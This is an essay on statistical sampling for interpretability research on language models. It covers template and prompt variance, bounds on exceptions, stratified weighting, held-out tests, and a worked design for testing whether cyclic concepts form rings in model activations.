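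*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which significance tests that ignored one source of variation produced, in extreme cases, at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. When a test ignores variation between stimuli, adding participants without adding stimuli makes the problem worse. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, accounting for that variation reduced the standardized effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. In a study of activations, the equivalent mistake is to generate more prompts from the same few templates.

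Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) argue in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, their reply to Clark, that matching can remove part of the problem. For instance, putting each of the seven day names into the same excerpt cancels any effect the excerpt has on all seven equally, but not its effect on the differences between days. If Monday and Tuesday are farther apart in news reports than in fiction, estimating their average distance across both still requires enough excerpts of each.

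The right unit of analysis can be several levels above the one a study counts. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested whether activations from one cyclic task could repair another task after they disabled part of the model. They made 161 comparisons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but averaged the results within each of 42 ordered pairs of tasks before estimating uncertainty, because the comparisons reused the same parts of the model.

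This is much better than treating the 161 comparisons as independent, but the 42 pairs come from seven tasks, and each task appears in 12 of them. The tasks also overlap, covering about three domains: letters (alphabet positions, chess files and musical notes), numbers (digits and clock positions) and the calendar (weekdays and months). For a claim about cyclic concepts in general, the sample size is therefore closer to three than to 161.

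### How templates limit precision

Suppose a researcher measures some quantity x on P prompts from each of T templates, such as how far an activation lies along a concept direction. For prompt p in template t,

x_tp = μ + a_t + e_tp,

where μ is the average over the whole population, a_t is the effect of the template, with variance σ_T², and e_tp is the remaining effect of the prompt, with variance σ_P². If the templates and prompts are independent random draws, the variance of the overall mean follows in three steps:

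1. Averaging the P prompts in one template reduces the prompt variance to σ_P²/P but leaves a_t unchanged.
2. Each template average therefore has variance σ_T² + σ_P²/P.
3. Averaging T independent template averages divides this by T, which gives

Var = σ_T²/T + σ_P²/(TP).

With σ_T² = 1 and σ_P² = 4, 500 prompts can give very different results:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
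|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.008 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.208 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

With five templates, the variance cannot fall below 0.2, however many prompts are used. A researcher who treated the 500 prompts in the five-template design as independent would calculate a variance of about 0.01, less than a twentieth of the true value. The resulting 95% confidence interval would contain μ only about a third of the time.

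Writing a new template usually takes more work than filling in an old one. If a template costs c_T and a prompt costs c_P, the most efficient number of prompts per template is

P = √(σ_P² c_T / (σ_T² c_P)).

With the same variances and a template that costs 25 times as much as a prompt, this gives 10 prompts per template.

For a claim about concepts, the formula gains another level. With C concepts, T separate templates for each and P prompts per template, the variance is

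σ_C²/C + σ_T²/(CT) + σ_P²/(CTP),

where σ_C² is the variance between concepts. If every concept uses the same T templates, adding concepts does not average out the effects that a template has on all of them. Those effects still contribute σ_T²/T.

A pilot study can estimate these variances, but it needs more than a few templates. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated ratings by three language models, each using four prompt wordings. The estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings to get a more stable estimate of the variance between wordings. Because it is hard to find enough models, a study can instead limit its claim to the ones it tested. In the simulated example, this raised a measure of reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies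 only to those three models' judgements.

### A bound on exceptions

Researchers often want to claim that nearly all concepts of some kind have a property. Suppose that a share q of them lack it. A randomly chosen concept has the property with probability 1 − q, so n randomly chosen concepts all have it with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit on the share of exceptions:

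q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Concepts tested, all with the property | Upper limit on exceptions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

If all three concepts tested have the property, most concepts could still lack it. When all n concepts tested have the property and n is at least about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of concepts that lack it is close to 3/n. With 30 concepts, a single failure raises this limit from 10% to 15%.

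The formula assumes a very large population. If only 40 eligible concepts exist and a random 20 all have the property, at most four of the 40 can plausibly lack it. If all 40 are tested and have the property, there are no exceptions to estimate.

This bound does not apply to famous concepts, because researchers did not choose them at random. Engels and colleagues searched for circles among clusters of sparse autoencoder features and identified days, months and years by hand. They then ranked 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by how hard each was to split into simpler features, and these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable multi-dimensional features. Someone could look through 1,000 clusters and report three circles whether circles are common or rare, so we can infer almost nothing about q from these three.

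Repeating the experiment on the same concepts doesn't help support a general claim either. Wurgaft, Feucht, Gupta and their colleagues all studied weekdays. We know much more about the weekday ring because of their work, but weekdays still count as one concept in support of a claim about cyclic concepts.

Desai and Pendharkar tested nine cyclic tasks. Qwen met their accuracy requirement on seven, and all seven passed a test for circular geometry. Llama 3.1 8B met the requirement on four, and three of those passed. If Qwen's seven tasks were a random sample, the result would show with 95% confidence that at most 35% of such tasks would fail the test. But the researchers chose the tasks themselves, and the accuracy requirement restricts the result to tasks that the model can do.

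*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni's paper, argues that generality comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common. A theory can support a claim about concepts that nobody has sampled. For example, Karkada and colleagues predict a ring wherever the co-occurrence of words depends on their distance around a cycle. But testing such a theory requires a sample that includes concepts for which it predicts no ring, and the famous examples include none.

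### Strata and weights

A simple random sample of concepts can miss important groups, such as common words, which random draws from a vocabulary list seldom include. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and sampling from each.

Words can usefully be stratified by frequency, category and concreteness. Frequent words have more varied uses and more training examples. Sampling across categories such as animals, emotions and professions keeps one kind of concept from dominating. Concreteness, or how directly people can perceive the thing a word refers to, matters because Hu and colleagues found that context shifts concrete words more uniformly than abstract ones. A study that used only concrete words like "hammer" would therefore make the effects of context look too uniform.

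If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the population and has a sample mean m_h, the estimate of the population mean is Σ W_h m_h. Its variance is Σ W_h² s_h²/n_h, where s_h² is the variance between concepts in the stratum and n_h is the number sampled. Four frequency bands, five categories and two levels of concreteness make 40 combinations, so sampling five concepts from each would require 200 concepts. Some combinations, such as abstract animals, will be empty or nearly empty, and researchers should merge them with others before seeing the results.

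The same formula can correct an estimate from a curated set whose mix of concepts differs from the target population's. Suppose a set contains 80 concrete and 20 abstract concepts, and a linear direction describes 90% of the concrete ones but only 50% of the abstract ones. The plain average is 82%. If 60% of the target population is abstract, the reweighted estimate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

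Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few concepts now have much more weight than the others. Each concrete concept has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each abstract one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, or 100²/200 = 50, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted concepts. Weights can't correct for a stratum with no sampled concepts, or for a researcher who picked the 20 abstract concepts because they looked promising.

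### Holding out groups and deciding when to stop

To check a general claim, researchers should hold out the kind of thing it generalizes to, such as whole templates for a claim about new wordings or whole domains for a claim about new domains. A random split of the prompts is not enough, because it leaves the same templates in both halves.

The held-out units must also play no part in any of the study's decisions. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), a study of language models that simulate survey respondents, divided 50 personality questions by trait and kept four questions per trait out of training. It still used those questions to help choose which version of the model to keep, so they were not a fully independent test. A harder test was a 60-question inventory that other researchers had developed separately.

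Researchers can also reduce their own influence on a sample by having someone else write the material. For *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), a writer who had not seen any results produced 45 new questions from the task definitions and two examples per task. The researchers fixed this set before they ran the models. Estimates from the new questions correlated at 0.82 with those from the original 181. The same method would work for templates, although one writer's habits could still affect all of them.

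A common rule is to keep adding data until the estimate stops changing, but this works only if the researcher adds the right units. If the number of templates stays at five, the mean stabilizes as the number of prompts grows, but in the earlier example it typically stabilizes about 0.45 away from μ.

Even with the right units, the mean can change little as templates are added while its error remains larger than that change. In that example, going from 40 templates to 50, with 10 prompts each, typically moves the mean by about 0.08, while the remaining error is about 0.17. It is therefore better to set a target for the standard error in advance, calculate the standard error from the template averages, and stop adding templates once it reaches the target. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant would raise the false positive rate.

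### A study of cyclic concepts from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to test whether cyclic concepts form circles. They first list the eligible concepts, which must have at least six values in an agreed cyclic order and enough occurrences of every value in a public corpus. Two people who have not seen any activations compile the list by searching reference works until new sources add nothing. The list will probably be short, with many calendars, zodiacs, compass points and musical scales. If it has 40 entries, the team can test all of them and avoid sampling error from the choice of concepts.

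The team uses ten of the 40 entries, including all the calendars, to choose a layer and check the method. This group includes weekdays and months because earlier studies had already shown that they form rings. The other 30 entries come from other domains, and the team doesn't look at their activations until the method is final. As controls, the team runs the same analysis on lists without a cycle, such as military ranks.

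The score has to measure how the values are arranged, not just whether a probe can tell them apart. Desai and Pendharkar fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle and tested it on new templates. Such a map can put distinct values in any circular order, so success on new templates may show only that the values remain distinguishable. Their prompts also stated the order of the cycle, which could itself create a ring in the activations.

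The team instead computes the share of the variation between values that follows one wave around the cycle. For a concept with K values, they estimate each centroid twice, from separate halves of the templates or documents, and subtract the average over values. This gives c_k and c′_k for value k. Let A be the sum of c_k cos(2πk/K) over all values and B the sum of c_k sin(2πk/K), with A′ and B′ for the other half. The ring score is

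R = 2(A·A′ + B·B′) / (K Σ c_k·c′_k).

Separate halves keep random errors from inflating the score. A perfect ring has R = 1, the four seasons in the earlier example have R = 0.89, and seven values at equal distances from one another have R = 0.33. The team compares this R with the R from other orders of the same values. K values have (K − 1)!/2 cyclic orders, which is 3 for four values, 12 for five and 60 for six. With four seasons, even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in three, so each concept needs at least six values.

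An open line can also have a high R. Twelve values at equal steps along a straight line have R = 0.63 and would easily pass the order test. The team therefore also divides the squared distance between the last and first values by the average squared distance between the other neighbouring pairs, again using both halves. This ratio is 1 for an even ring and 121 for the straight line. Setting the limit at 2 allows for rings as uneven as the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B.

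For the curated set, someone who has not seen the results writes 30 templates per concept, and the team inserts every value into each. No template mentions the order or a second value. Half make the cyclic meaning clear, as in "She was born in the Year of the Rat", and half do not, as in "He saw a rat". The team scores the two halves separately.

For the corpus sample, they collect 200 excerpts per value, no more than one from any document. They draw equally from news, fiction, reference works and forum posts, then weight the results by each type's share of the target population. They also take 200 of the excerpts for each concept and insert each of the other values in turn, as Gupta and colleagues did. With 12 values and 16 tokens per excerpt, the corpus sample comes to about 74,000 tokens per concept, or three million for 40 concepts. This takes very little computation.

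The two samples together can separate explanations that neither could separate alone:

| Where the ring appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Templates and both versions of the corpus excerpts | The word itself carries the ring in ordinary use |
| Only templates that make the meaning clear | The model needs context to treat the values as a cycle |
| Original excerpts but not swapped ones | The surrounding text produces the ring |
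| Swapped excerpts but not original ones | Differences between contexts hide the ring |

Chinese zodiac animals are a useful test of whether context can produce a ring. In most text, "rat" and "ox" probably occur together for reasons that have little to do with the zodiac, so the theory of Karkada and colleagues would predict no ring in the corpus sample. A ring that appeared only in the templates about birth years would show that context can produce one.

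The team runs the study on six models from different developers and reports each model's results separately. To compare two models, they calculate the difference in R for each concept and average the differences, because *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends paired comparisons when models share items. They estimate uncertainty by resampling whole templates and documents. They expect one or two of the 30 concepts to pass the order test by chance at the 5% level.

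If, in five models, 24 of the 30 concepts passed both tests in the templates and the original excerpts, the team could write, "In five of six base models, 24 of 30 cyclic concepts from outside the calendar formed a ring in both written templates and web text." That result would not support the broader claim that language models represent cyclic concepts as circles. Studying the six exceptions would be the best way to learn why the pattern doesn't always hold.

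### The least sample for each claim

In the table below, the minimum numbers of concepts follow from the formulas above, and the minimum numbers of templates and documents are judgements. There is no published standard for any of these minimums. Each row assumes random sampling from a defined population, suitable controls and enough activations for stable centroids.

| Claim | What to sample | Least sample |
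|---|---|---|
| The shape occurs in one model and one template | Prompts | One template with every value |
| It holds for one concept in new wordings | Templates | 30, with some held out whole |
| It holds for one concept in ordinary text | Documents | 200 per value, covering every text type in the claim |
| More than half of the concepts have it | Concepts | 5 if all have it, 8 if one lacks it |
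| At least 90% of the concepts have it | Concepts | 29, all with the property |
| At least 99% of the concepts have it | Concepts | 299, all with the property |
| The share that has it, to within 10 percentage points | Concepts | About 100 |
| At least 90% of domains have it | Domains | 29, all with the property |
| Every concept has it | Concepts | The complete list |
| Not every concept has it | Concepts | One clear exception |
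| It holds for language models in general | Models and training runs | No known minimum, so name the models and report each one |
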